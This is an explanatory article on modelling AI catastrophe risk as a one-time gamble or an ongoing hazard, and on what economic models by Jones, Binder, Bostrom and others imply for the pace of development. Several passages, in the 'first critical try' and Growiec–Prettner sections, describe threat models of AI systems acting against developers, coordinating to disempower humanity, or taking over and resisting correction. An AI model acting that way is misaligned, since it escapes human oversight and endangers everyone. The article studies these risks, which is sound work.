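# One-time risk or ongoing hazard: how to model AI catastrophe, and what it means for the pace of development

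## Absorbing states, hazard rates and one-time risks

Some AI researchers and philosophers think that artificial intelligence could cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They disagree about how likely this is and whether slower development would reduce the risk, partly because they model the danger differently. One approach treats it as a gamble that the world takes once, for instance when a company launches a system far more capable than any human. Another treats it as a risk that recurs every month or year for as long as dangerous systems exist. The two models can give the same total probability of catastrophe but lead to opposite advice on the pace of development, because waiting adds to the total risk only if the risk recurs.

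### From a monthly chance to a total

The simplest model has two states, one before the catastrophe and one after it. Each month there is some chance of moving from the first to the second, and no chance of returning. Probability theorists call the second an absorbing state because nothing ever leaves it. Authors differ on what counts as the catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic theory paper on technological progress and survival, include extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI companies, means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The arithmetic is the same for both definitions because it depends only on the catastrophe being permanent.

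Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a month. The probability of avoiding it is 0.99 for one month, 0.99 × 0.99 for two, and 0.99 to the twelfth power, or 88.6 percent, for a year. The risk over the year is therefore 11.4 percent. This is slightly less than the 12 percent given by adding the monthly risks, because each month's 1 percent applies only if catastrophe hasn't already happened.

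Most of the literature works in continuous time, where the basic quantity is the hazard rate h: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In a very short interval of length Δ, the probability of having survived shrinks by the fraction hΔ. Summing the hazard rate from the start up to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), which is the area under the hazard curve. The probability of surviving to time t is then

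S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

and the probability of catastrophe by that date is 1 − e^(−H(t)). To go the other way, from a probability P to a cumulative hazard, the formula is H = −ln(1 − P).

| Hazard rate | Duration | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a month | 1 year | 0.12 | 11 percent |
| 1 percent a year | 40 years | 0.40 | 33 percent |
| 1 percent a year | 69 years | 0.69 | 50 percent |
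| 7.7 percent a month | 18 months | 1.39 | 75 percent |
| 1 percent a year | 300 years | 3.00 | 95 percent |

The 75 percent in the table comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Gan reports, it is the probability of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figure is the group's judgment, not a measurement. It corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39, which is also the starting point for *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another economic model of the same period.

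Economists convert probabilities into cumulative hazards because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added together, including across independent sources. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping each company's existential risk, for example at 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran at that cap for a year, and their risks were independent, the cumulative hazard would be 0.36 and the chance of catastrophe 30 percent. The conversion also helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that a safety measure that halves the hazard also halves the probability of catastrophe. Halving the hazard at every moment reduces a 75 percent risk to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent, and a second halving reduces it to 29 percent.

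### Surviving indefinitely

A hazard rate that never falls makes catastrophe certain eventually, and a smaller constant rate only delays it. At 1 percent a year, the average wait is 100 years. The chance of surviving a century is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 22,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general condition is that the world has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely if and only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. A hazard that falls towards zero for ever can still fail this condition, because the area beneath it can be infinite. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 50 years, the area is about 0.72, so the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is 49 percent. If it instead declines from 1 percent as 1/(100 + t), where t is the number of years from now, it falls to 0.5 percent after a century and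 0.1 percent after nine centuries, but this decline is too slow for the area to be finite. The probability of surviving to year t is then 100/(100 + t), which is 50 percent after a century, 9 percent after a millennium, and zero in the limit.

"Indefinitely" here leaves out asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers, which no AI policy would remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set these aside, citing an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, which is negligible next to the figures discussed for AI.

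### Equal values, different responses to delay

A one-time risk fits into the same framework. A gamble with a one-third chance of catastrophe has a cumulative hazard of −ln(2/3), or about 0.41. All of it accrues at the moment of the gamble, and the hazard rate is zero before and after.

To compare a one-time risk with a steady hazard, suppose the world enjoys a benefit of 1 a year forever, and an evaluator discounts future benefits at 2 percent a year. With no danger, the stream is worth 1/0.02 = 50. Under a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year, the world survives to year t with probability e^(−0.01t), so the evaluator multiplies that year's benefit by this probability as well as by the ordinary discount factor e^(−0.02t). This is the same as discounting at 3 percent, and it lowers the value to 1/0.03 = 33.3. A one-time risk of one third, taken today, also lowers the value to 33.3, because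 it leaves a two-thirds chance of the full 50.

So the evaluator is indifferent between the two worlds, even though catastrophe is eventually certain under the steady hazard and the one-time gamble leaves a two-in-three chance that it never happens. Discounting produces this result because it gives little weight to the distant centuries, when most of the loss from the steady hazard occurs. In general, a permanent hazard h is equivalent to a one-time risk of h/(r + h), where r is the discount rate. An evaluator who discounted at 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent would accept a one-time risk of up to 91 percent to eliminate the same 1 percent hazard.

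Delay also has different effects in the two worlds. In the world with the steady hazard, suppose engineers can install a remedy that removes the danger completely. Installing it today restores the full value of 50. Waiting ten years to install it exposes the world to a 9.5 percent risk of catastrophe in the meantime and lowers the value to 45.7. In the other world, suppose the one-time risk is unavoidable but can be postponed. Postponing it for ten years leaves the total risk at one third and raises the value from 33.3 to 36.4, because the world has ten safe years first. If researchers used those years to reduce the risk to a quarter, the value would be 39.8.

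These figures assume that the benefit has already begun. If it began only after the gamble, waiting ten years would mean giving up ten years of benefit, and the case for delay would depend on how fast the risk falls during that time.

### Pollution, thresholds and random triggers

Economists developed most of these methods to study environmental disasters. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, trace this research to Cropper (1976), who analysed an economy in which a catastrophe cuts utility to zero and becomes more probable as pollution rises. Kamien and Schwartz (1971) had already used similar mathematics to model machinery failure. In the 1980s William Reed showed how to remove the randomness from the planner's problem, in which the date of collapse is random, by building the survival probability into the objective. Clarke and Reed (1994),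 in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied an irreversible catastrophe whose risk never decreases as pollution accumulates.

The step from 2 percent to 3 percent in the valuation above is a standard result of this work. For events that destroy all value, which de Zeeuw and Zemel call "doomsday" events in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, the hazard rate is in effect added to the discount rate. A planner who faces a constant hazard that nothing can influence therefore becomes more impatient, and the best plan is to use up the resource faster, since it may not be there tomorrow. If pollution itself raises the hazard, the planner also has a reason to pollute less, because restraint now improves the chance of having a future. In most doomsday models the net effect is ambiguous. An exception is the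 growing economy in Tsur and Zemel's *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks* (2007), where the best policy brings greenhouse gas emissions to a complete halt at a finite date. An unregulated market in the same model pushes emissions to their maximum, because no single polluter takes account of the effect on everyone else's risk.

For AI, the most useful distinction in this literature is between two kinds of trigger for a catastrophe. Tsur and Zemel (2012) describe both in their survey of the field, *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*. In the first case, the trigger is random. A polluted lake may tip over in any given year, depending on the weather, and the chance depends on how polluted the lake is now. Holding pollution steady does not make the lake safe, because it could still tip over in any later year. In the second case,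 the trigger is a fixed threshold whose position nobody knows. If pollution has reached a certain level without disaster, the threshold must be higher, so staying at that level carries no risk and only exceeding it does. *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) analysed climate change in this second way and found a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to stay put, with emissions equal to what nature removes. If the risk of catastrophe is ignored, there is only one such level.

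### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom drew a closely related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls step risks "transition risks". The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction but notes a few earlier mentions, including one by Nick Beckstead in 2013. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid impact. Without any effort at deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029, which gives a reason to deal with state risks as soon as possible. A step risk arises only once the transition begins and generally does not depend on how long the transition lasts, so there is no presumption for or against postponing it. Andy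 Fitch, interviewing Ord about *The Precipice*, summed up the practical difference by asking which risks humanity must address as quickly as possible and which as carefully as possible.

The EA Forum entry also associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, and it calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. The association is loose, since nuclear weapons are a human invention but the danger of nuclear war accrues for every year that the arsenals exist. Classifying AI as a step risk is also open to doubt, and Gan's model includes both kinds. In that model, using an AI system of a given capability adds state hazard every month, because each month gives the system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds step hazard for every unit of capability gained, regardless of how fast the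 gain comes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes the division an adjustable parameter. Total hazard at full speed stays at ln 4, with a share ω from state hazard and the remaining 1 − ω from step hazard. The calibration is explicitly illustrative, and no observation of real AI systems determines ω.

### The first critical try

The view at the far end of the range is that nearly all the danger comes from one step. Its best-known statement is *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AGI Ruin* argues that developers must get alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals they intend) right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive a failure at the dangerous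 level to try again. MIRI attributes most of the lethality to having only one such try, and grants that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

A first critical try can be modeled as a single spike in the hazard rate, but that spike can be any height. The essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* points out that a sip from a newly bought bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could contain deadly poison, and nobody worries about it. The moon landing worked on the first attempt because engineers had learned enough in settings where they could recover from failure. Pessimism about AI therefore also requires the premise that experience with weaker systems will not carry over to the dangerous ones.

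The single spike also requires the danger to be close to zero both before and after the event, and the assumption about afterward is hard to defend. MIRI itself compares powerful systems at work to "nuclear cores that require actively maintained design properties" to avoid a meltdown, which describes a state risk. It also expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If six developers each made one attempt with an independent 10 percent risk, the total risk would be 47 percent. MIRI's answer is that the first successful system must do something drastic enough to prevent all later attempts, so the one-gamble model holds only if that prevention is permanent.

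*On first critical tries in AI alignment* treats a single decisive moment as less certain. It defines the first critical try as the first point at which AI could disempower all of humanity if it tried. Whether this happens depends on which AI is meant. A single system might never reach that point if the rest of the world, including other AI systems, stays strong enough to resist it. A group of systems able to coordinate is harder to rule out. Many systems could also seize power separately over a long period, with time for people to notice and correct each case before the next. Even if a first critical try occurs, developers may not recognise it at the time, and a more powerful system may bring another one later.

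A long enough series of such tries amounts to a hazard rate. Ten tries with a 4 percent risk each carry a total risk of 34 percent, about the same as the single gamble with a one-third risk. One try every year, without end, is a steady hazard of about 4 percent a year, and the probability of catastrophe then approaches 100 percent over time.

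## How much risk to accept: a one-time gamble compared with a yearly hazard

Whether a given chance of catastrophe is worth taking depends on what people gain if they survive. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), models AI risk first as a constant yearly hazard that lasts as long as people use AI, then as a single gamble at launch (journal version: *The AI Dilemma*, *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). In both models, a hypothetical planner weighs faster economic growth against human extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

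### When to stop running a dangerous AI

In the first model the planner runs the AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g and reaches c = c₀e^(gT), while the world survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly hazard. Growth ends when the AI is switched off, and the survivors consume c forever. A person consuming c gets utility u(c) each year, and being dead counts as zero. The planner chooses T to maximise

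e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so neither affects the best T.

To find the stopping point, suppose the planner considers running the AI a little longer. Consumption rises at the rate g·c, and each extra unit of it adds the marginal utility u′(c), so the gain per unit of time is g·c·u′(c). The cost is the hazard multiplied by everything that extinction would destroy, δ·u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which gives the rule

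v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c·u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

For γ of 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, because they have a better life to lose. If γ is above 1, another 10 percent of consumption also matters less to them. The planner therefore runs the AI until life is too valuable to keep risking. The same effect explains why a rich society may choose to slow its own growth in Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model.

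Jones sets the growth rate with AI, g, at 10 percent a year, compared with a long-run US average of 2 percent. He tries values of 1 and 2 percent a year for the hazard, δ, which he calls "completely made up". At 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the utility function. The standard one is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1. Jones normalizes today's consumption to 1 and sets the constant ū so that v equals 6 at that level.

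With γ = 1 (log utility), v(c) is 6 + ln c. Consumption has to rise 55-fold for v(c) to reach 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, so consumption has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2 percent.

At a hazard of 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The decision to start depends only on today's v, and with 10 percent growth the break-even hazard is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Below that level, the curvature of utility, γ, determines how long to run the AI. Even a planner with log utility would run it for less than seven years if the hazard were 1.5 percent a year.

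The v of 6 is an American average, and v varies widely between people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for the same growth, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8 percent. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more AI risk than rich ones. Jones also warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be less averse to risk than the average person.

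### An amount of use, not a date

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the risk and all the growth arrive at once. The planner picks T, the world immediately survives or doesn't, and the survivors start consuming c right away. T, including the "40 years" here, therefore measures how much the AI is used rather than calendar time, and using the AI now is equivalent in the model to using it in thirty years.

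With a yearly hazard δ and a growth rate g, the cumulative hazard of raising consumption from c₀ to c over T years is δT, which equals (δ/g) × ln(c/c₀). For a given rise in consumption, total risk therefore depends only on the ratio of hazard to growth. If acceleration doubled both the growth rate and the yearly hazard, the world would reach the same income in half the time at the same total risk. If it doubled growth but left the yearly hazard at 1 percent, the cumulative hazard would halve.

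But the planner would continue past the old income. With 20 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the AI should run until v reaches 20. For γ = 2, that takes 5.5 years and carries a 5 percent risk, slightly more than before. For log utility, it takes 70 years and carries a 50 percent risk. Faster growth reduces the risk of each gain in income, but the planner pursues so many more gains that the total risk rises.

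### The largest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's second model puts time back in and turns the danger into a single event. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Launching the AI kills everyone immediately with probability δ, which now stands for a one-time risk. If that does not happen, growth is 10 percent a year from then on. The planner launches if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) exceeds U(without AI), where U is the discounted total of future utility. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

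δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

When γ = 2 and today's consumption equals 1, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c. Jones's planner discounts at 2 percent a year, half of which is the mortality rate, so a constant 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The planner subtracts the value of the 1/c term from this, and that term shrinks as people get richer. With 2 percent growth the deduction is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, leaving 325. With 10 percent growth it is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, leaving 341.7. The cutoff δ* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

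| Curvature γ | Yearly hazard of 1 percent: best amount of use | Total risk at that amount | One-time cutoff: 10 percent growth | One-time cutoff: infinite consumption | One-time cutoff: 10 percent growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-time model) | 40 years | 33 percent | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4 percent | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
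| 3 | 2.4 years | 2 percent | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

The results in the column for infinite consumption depend heavily on whether utility has an upper limit. If AI made everyone infinitely rich on the day of its launch, the deduction in the example would vanish and the future would be worth 350, only slightly more than the 341.7 from 10 percent growth. The gain is small because yearly utility can never exceed 7 and today's average American is already at 6. Ordinary growth would close much of that gap anyway. Log utility has no upper limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses a γ above 1.

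*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds the same dependence in a broader set of scenarios. In its model, only unbounded utility can overturn the case for caution, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* written for the effective altruism community, passes on the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products may raise the ceiling over time. Even an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If AI lifted the ceiling in the example from 7 to 8, and ordinary growth left it at 7, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7 to 19 percent.

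### Longer lives and distant generations

The cutoffs change much more if AI also lengthens lives. Jones considers an AI that halves mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2, the effective discount rate drops to 1.5 percent, the future with AI is worth 458 instead of 341.7, and the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. With γ = 3, it rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Faster growth contributes little to this. With γ = 2, halving mortality would justify a 26 percent risk even if growth stayed at 2 percent. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life, which Jones describes as being "in the same units" as existential risk.

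A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the distant future, can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI brings only consumption, the cutoff falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because the planner would be risking an almost unlimited future for a limited gain. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises. In Jones's example, the effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The future with AI is therefore worth about eleven times as much as the one without it, so even with γ = 3 the planner would accept a 91 percent risk of extinction.

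Such a large figure comes partly from how the model treats population. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person at full value. Jones shows that the argument does not require permanent population growth. With a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The result still depends heavily on how the planner values population. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) compared several versions, assuming that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk was 52 percent when each additional person counted fully, and 8 percent when additional people counted for less as the population grew.

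Jones acknowledges that the mortality result also assumes a planner who considers the certain death of 10 percent of the population as bad as a 10 percent chance that everybody dies, since each individual faces the same risk either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and for them the cutoffs should be lower. Commenters on the LessWrong thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* also objected that AI's benefits would probably go to some people far more than others, and that today's link between wealth and wellbeing may not hold for digital minds.

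These assumptions matter at the levels of risk that AI researchers report. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them by Grace and colleagues (2024), the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With γ = 2, a planner who expected AI only to speed up growth would refuse the gamble at either level of risk, though only narrowly at 5 percent. A planner who expected it to halve mortality as well would accept the gamble at both levels.

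### What the two models imply about pace

The first model's total risks of 33, 4 and 2 percent are close to the second model's cutoffs of 35, 4.9 and 1.9 percent, but they measure different things. The total risks are those at the best stopping point, where the planner is better off than if the AI had never run. The cutoffs are the highest risks the planner would accept for an all-or-nothing prize, and at those levels, using the AI is no better than going without it. With log utility, for example, the planner would accept a risk of up to 40 percent to get the 55-fold rise in consumption as a single package. If free to choose how much to use the AI, the same planner would stop at 33 percent, because beyond that point further growth isn't worth the added danger.

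Under a yearly hazard, the planner can use the AI for a while and then switch it off, since each year without it avoids some risk. Under a one-time gamble, switching it off later doesn't reduce the risk, because the danger is over once the AI has been launched safely. It would only sacrifice growth.

Neither model lets the planner wait for the risk to fall. If the one-time risk is 10 percent and the cutoff is 4.9 percent, the planner's best choice is never to launch, but only because the model holds the risk fixed. Jones points out that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower, and to apply the cutoff once it can't be reduced further. Choosing how long to wait requires a model in which the risk changes over time.

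A risk cutoff meant for one gamble is also a poor rule for a series of gambles, as harsimony notes. A society that accepted a 29 percent risk at each of ten turning points would have a 3 percent chance of surviving them all.

Growiec and Prettner question whether the danger would be over after a successful launch. In their scenarios, an AI that takes over the main decisions in society may begin with the right goals and still cause a catastrophe later, if it does not correct those goals as circumstances change. They write the total probability of catastrophe as

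p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that it resists later correction. If all four are 50 percent, which they offer as an illustration of complete ignorance, the total is 19 percent, and a third of it comes from the delayed path. A planner who compared Jones's cutoff only with the danger on launch day would miss that third.

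### Ordinary growth and the option to pause

Houlden added calendar time to the yearly-hazard model. The risk now accrues year by year while the AI runs, and the economy grows at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. A year of AI therefore adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction destroys a world that would have become richer even without AI.

With γ = 1.01, 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent hazard, including ordinary growth shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15. With more strongly curved utility (γ = 2) and the same growth and hazard, the planner doesn't run the AI at all if the discount rate is below 7 percent, whereas in Jones's version the AI runs for 4.5 years. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI raises growth to 30 percent.

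Houlden then asked whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if researchers used it to lower the hazard. Houlden assumed that the AI would deliver 30 percent growth and that the pause would reduce its hazard from 1 percent a year to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause made the planner worse off, because delaying such rapid growth by half a year lost more value than the small gain in safety added. The pause helped only when utility had low curvature and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell by the larger amount. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while the losses were around 0.4 percent.

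In the last version the planner chooses the length of the pause, and the hazard falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. Houlden originally reported pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases, which cut the hazard to 0.6 and 0.27 percent, and no pause when utility was more strongly curved. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction because the code had found local optima, choices that beat nearby alternatives but not some further away. With the corrected code, pausing is best in cases where the original table showed no pause.

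Such a mistake can arise, for example, when γ = 2, the discount rate is 2 percent and the hazard falls by 10 percent a year. If the planner launches immediately, the best plan is to run the AI for 2.4 years, which makes the future worth 1.2 percent more than with no AI. After a 20-year pause, the hazard is down to 0.14 percent a year, so the planner can run the AI for nearly eight years at a total risk of only 1 percent. Seen from today, that plan makes the future worth 2.1 percent more than with no AI, even though the rapid growth starts two decades later. A search that tried only slightly longer or shorter pauses could easily miss the later launch.

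So strongly curved utility does not rule out a pause. It reduces the value of growth from AI, so less is lost by waiting for it. The result requires the hazard to keep falling for twenty years, and Houlden cautions that a pause achieves this only if people invest in safety during it.

### Paying to reduce a one-time risk

Jones returned to the one-time gamble with a different question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what share of income people should spend on making it safer. The gamble comes at the end of a period of T years, ten in the baseline. Spending x during the period lowers the risk from δ₀ to

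δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx),

where φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, N is the number of people paying and α measures how well the spending works. People should spend until the last dollar is worth as much in added survival as in consumption.

The sums are large because governments already place a high value on life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which can be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. That counts only people now alive, and including a future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP.

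Nobody knows how much this spending would reduce the risk, and the result depends on it. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that this is far above current spending, and described the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because slowing down alone would not stop the others. One remedy Jones suggests is a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

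The model fixes the date of the gamble, but Jones's results for different dates bear on the case for delay. If the gamble is five years away, people should spend 16.9 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, which lowers it to 0.78 percent. If it is twenty years away, spending 10.2 percent a year lowers the risk to 0.62 percent. The later date means less risk and less spending each year, though total spending rises from about 0.8 to 2 years of GDP. The comparison omits what people would lose by waiting fifteen more years for the benefits of AI.

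## When to take a one-time risk that falls while other dangers continue

Waiting until a superintelligence is safer to launch also carries risks. In the meantime, a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that it might have prevented could occur, and people continue to die of ordinary causes. Several models therefore treat launching AI as a one-time risk that falls over time, and all other dangers as a background hazard that accumulates until the launch.

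### Binder's rule

Binder (2021) set out the simplest version in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as a "minimalist timing model". Humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time t. The launch succeeds with probability p(t), and a failed launch kills everyone. Until then there is a background hazard λ of extinction from other causes, so the world survives to time t with probability S(t). A successful launch ends all these dangers for good. The planner cares only about reaching that safe outcome, and so maximises

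S(t) × p(t).

Economic growth and the curvature of utility, which determine Jones's cutoffs, play no part.

Suppose the planner waits a little longer, for a short time Δ. Safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by p′Δ, where p′ is the speed of improvement. Over the same interval the background hazard destroys the world with probability λΔ, and with it the chance p of success. Waiting pays as long as p′Δ is greater than λΔ × p, which means

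p′/p > λ.

The planner should therefore wait while the chance of success is growing, in percentage terms, faster than the background hazard.

The rule becomes more concrete if the launch risk, 1 − p, falls at a constant rate b. The planner should then launch when the risk has fallen to

λ/(λ + b).

If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls at 10 percent a year, the chance of success starts at 80 percent and at first rises by 2 percentage points a year, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. If the background hazard of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is clearly worthwhile. The formula gives a target launch risk of 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes 30 years to reach. If the background hazard is 2.5 percent a year, it exactly cancels the gain from waiting, and the planner should launch now.

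| Launch after | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success, hazard of 0.1 percent a year | Overall chance of success, hazard of 2.5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 10 years | 7 percent | 92 percent | 72 percent |
| 30 years | 1 percent | 96 percent | 47 percent |
| 60 years | 0.05 percent | 94 percent | 22 percent |

With the lower hazard, waiting 30 years too long loses 2 percentage points, while launching 30 years too early loses 16. With the higher hazard, every delay makes the outcome worse.

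If the background hazard never falls, the planner should eventually launch, however dangerous the launch is, because never launching means certain extinction. This doesn't hold if the background hazard fades quickly enough for its total over time to stay finite. The rule also covers only the next moment, so if safety research is slow now but will speed up later, a long wait can still be best even when p′/p is below λ today. Houlden's search for the best pause missed some later launches for a similar reason.

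### Launching early out of fear for oneself

A typical person has about 40 years left to live, so their chance of dying averages roughly 2.5 percent a year. Most estimates of the risk of human extinction are far lower. In Binder's model, people who care mainly about their own survival use the larger number and launch too early from humanity's point of view. A government that fears for its own existence makes the same error on a smaller scale. If it put its risk of being destroyed in a war at 1 percent a year, it would launch after eight years, at a risk of 9 percent, although waiting thirty years would be better for humanity as a whole.

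Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase existential risk by making a launch attractive to someone who would otherwise have held back. Suppose the launch risk is 30 percent and a new technique cuts it to 20 percent. A developer who faces a personal hazard of 2.5 percent would have waited four years for the risk to fall to 20 percent, but now launches immediately at that same risk. Humanity is worse off if a treaty or a regulator would have stopped that developer during those four years.

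### Bostrom's 97 percent

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would be best for people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The background hazard is therefore ordinary death. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease.

The first version offers only two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

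(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or if x is below 97 percent.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the calculation considers only life expectancy and ignores much else that matters. It also counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, Bostrom's formulas give a threshold of 44 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent even without discounting. The 97 percent threshold comes from comparing launching with never launching, so it is not an argument against waiting for the risk to fall.

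### How long people alive today should wait

The second version allows waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This is almost Binder's formula, with individual death in place of extinction. The small term m₁ appears because the years people live while waiting now have value.

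| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Best wait if risk is now 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | None | None | None | None |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
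| 90 percent | 1 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The waits come from Bostrom's results, except for the 31-year wait, which the working paper gives as 14.3 years. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. With an initial risk of 50 percent, if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, no delay is worthwhile, because the deaths during the wait outweigh the reduction in risk. If it falls by 90 percent a year, most of the danger is gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest worthwhile wait is just under ten years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year.

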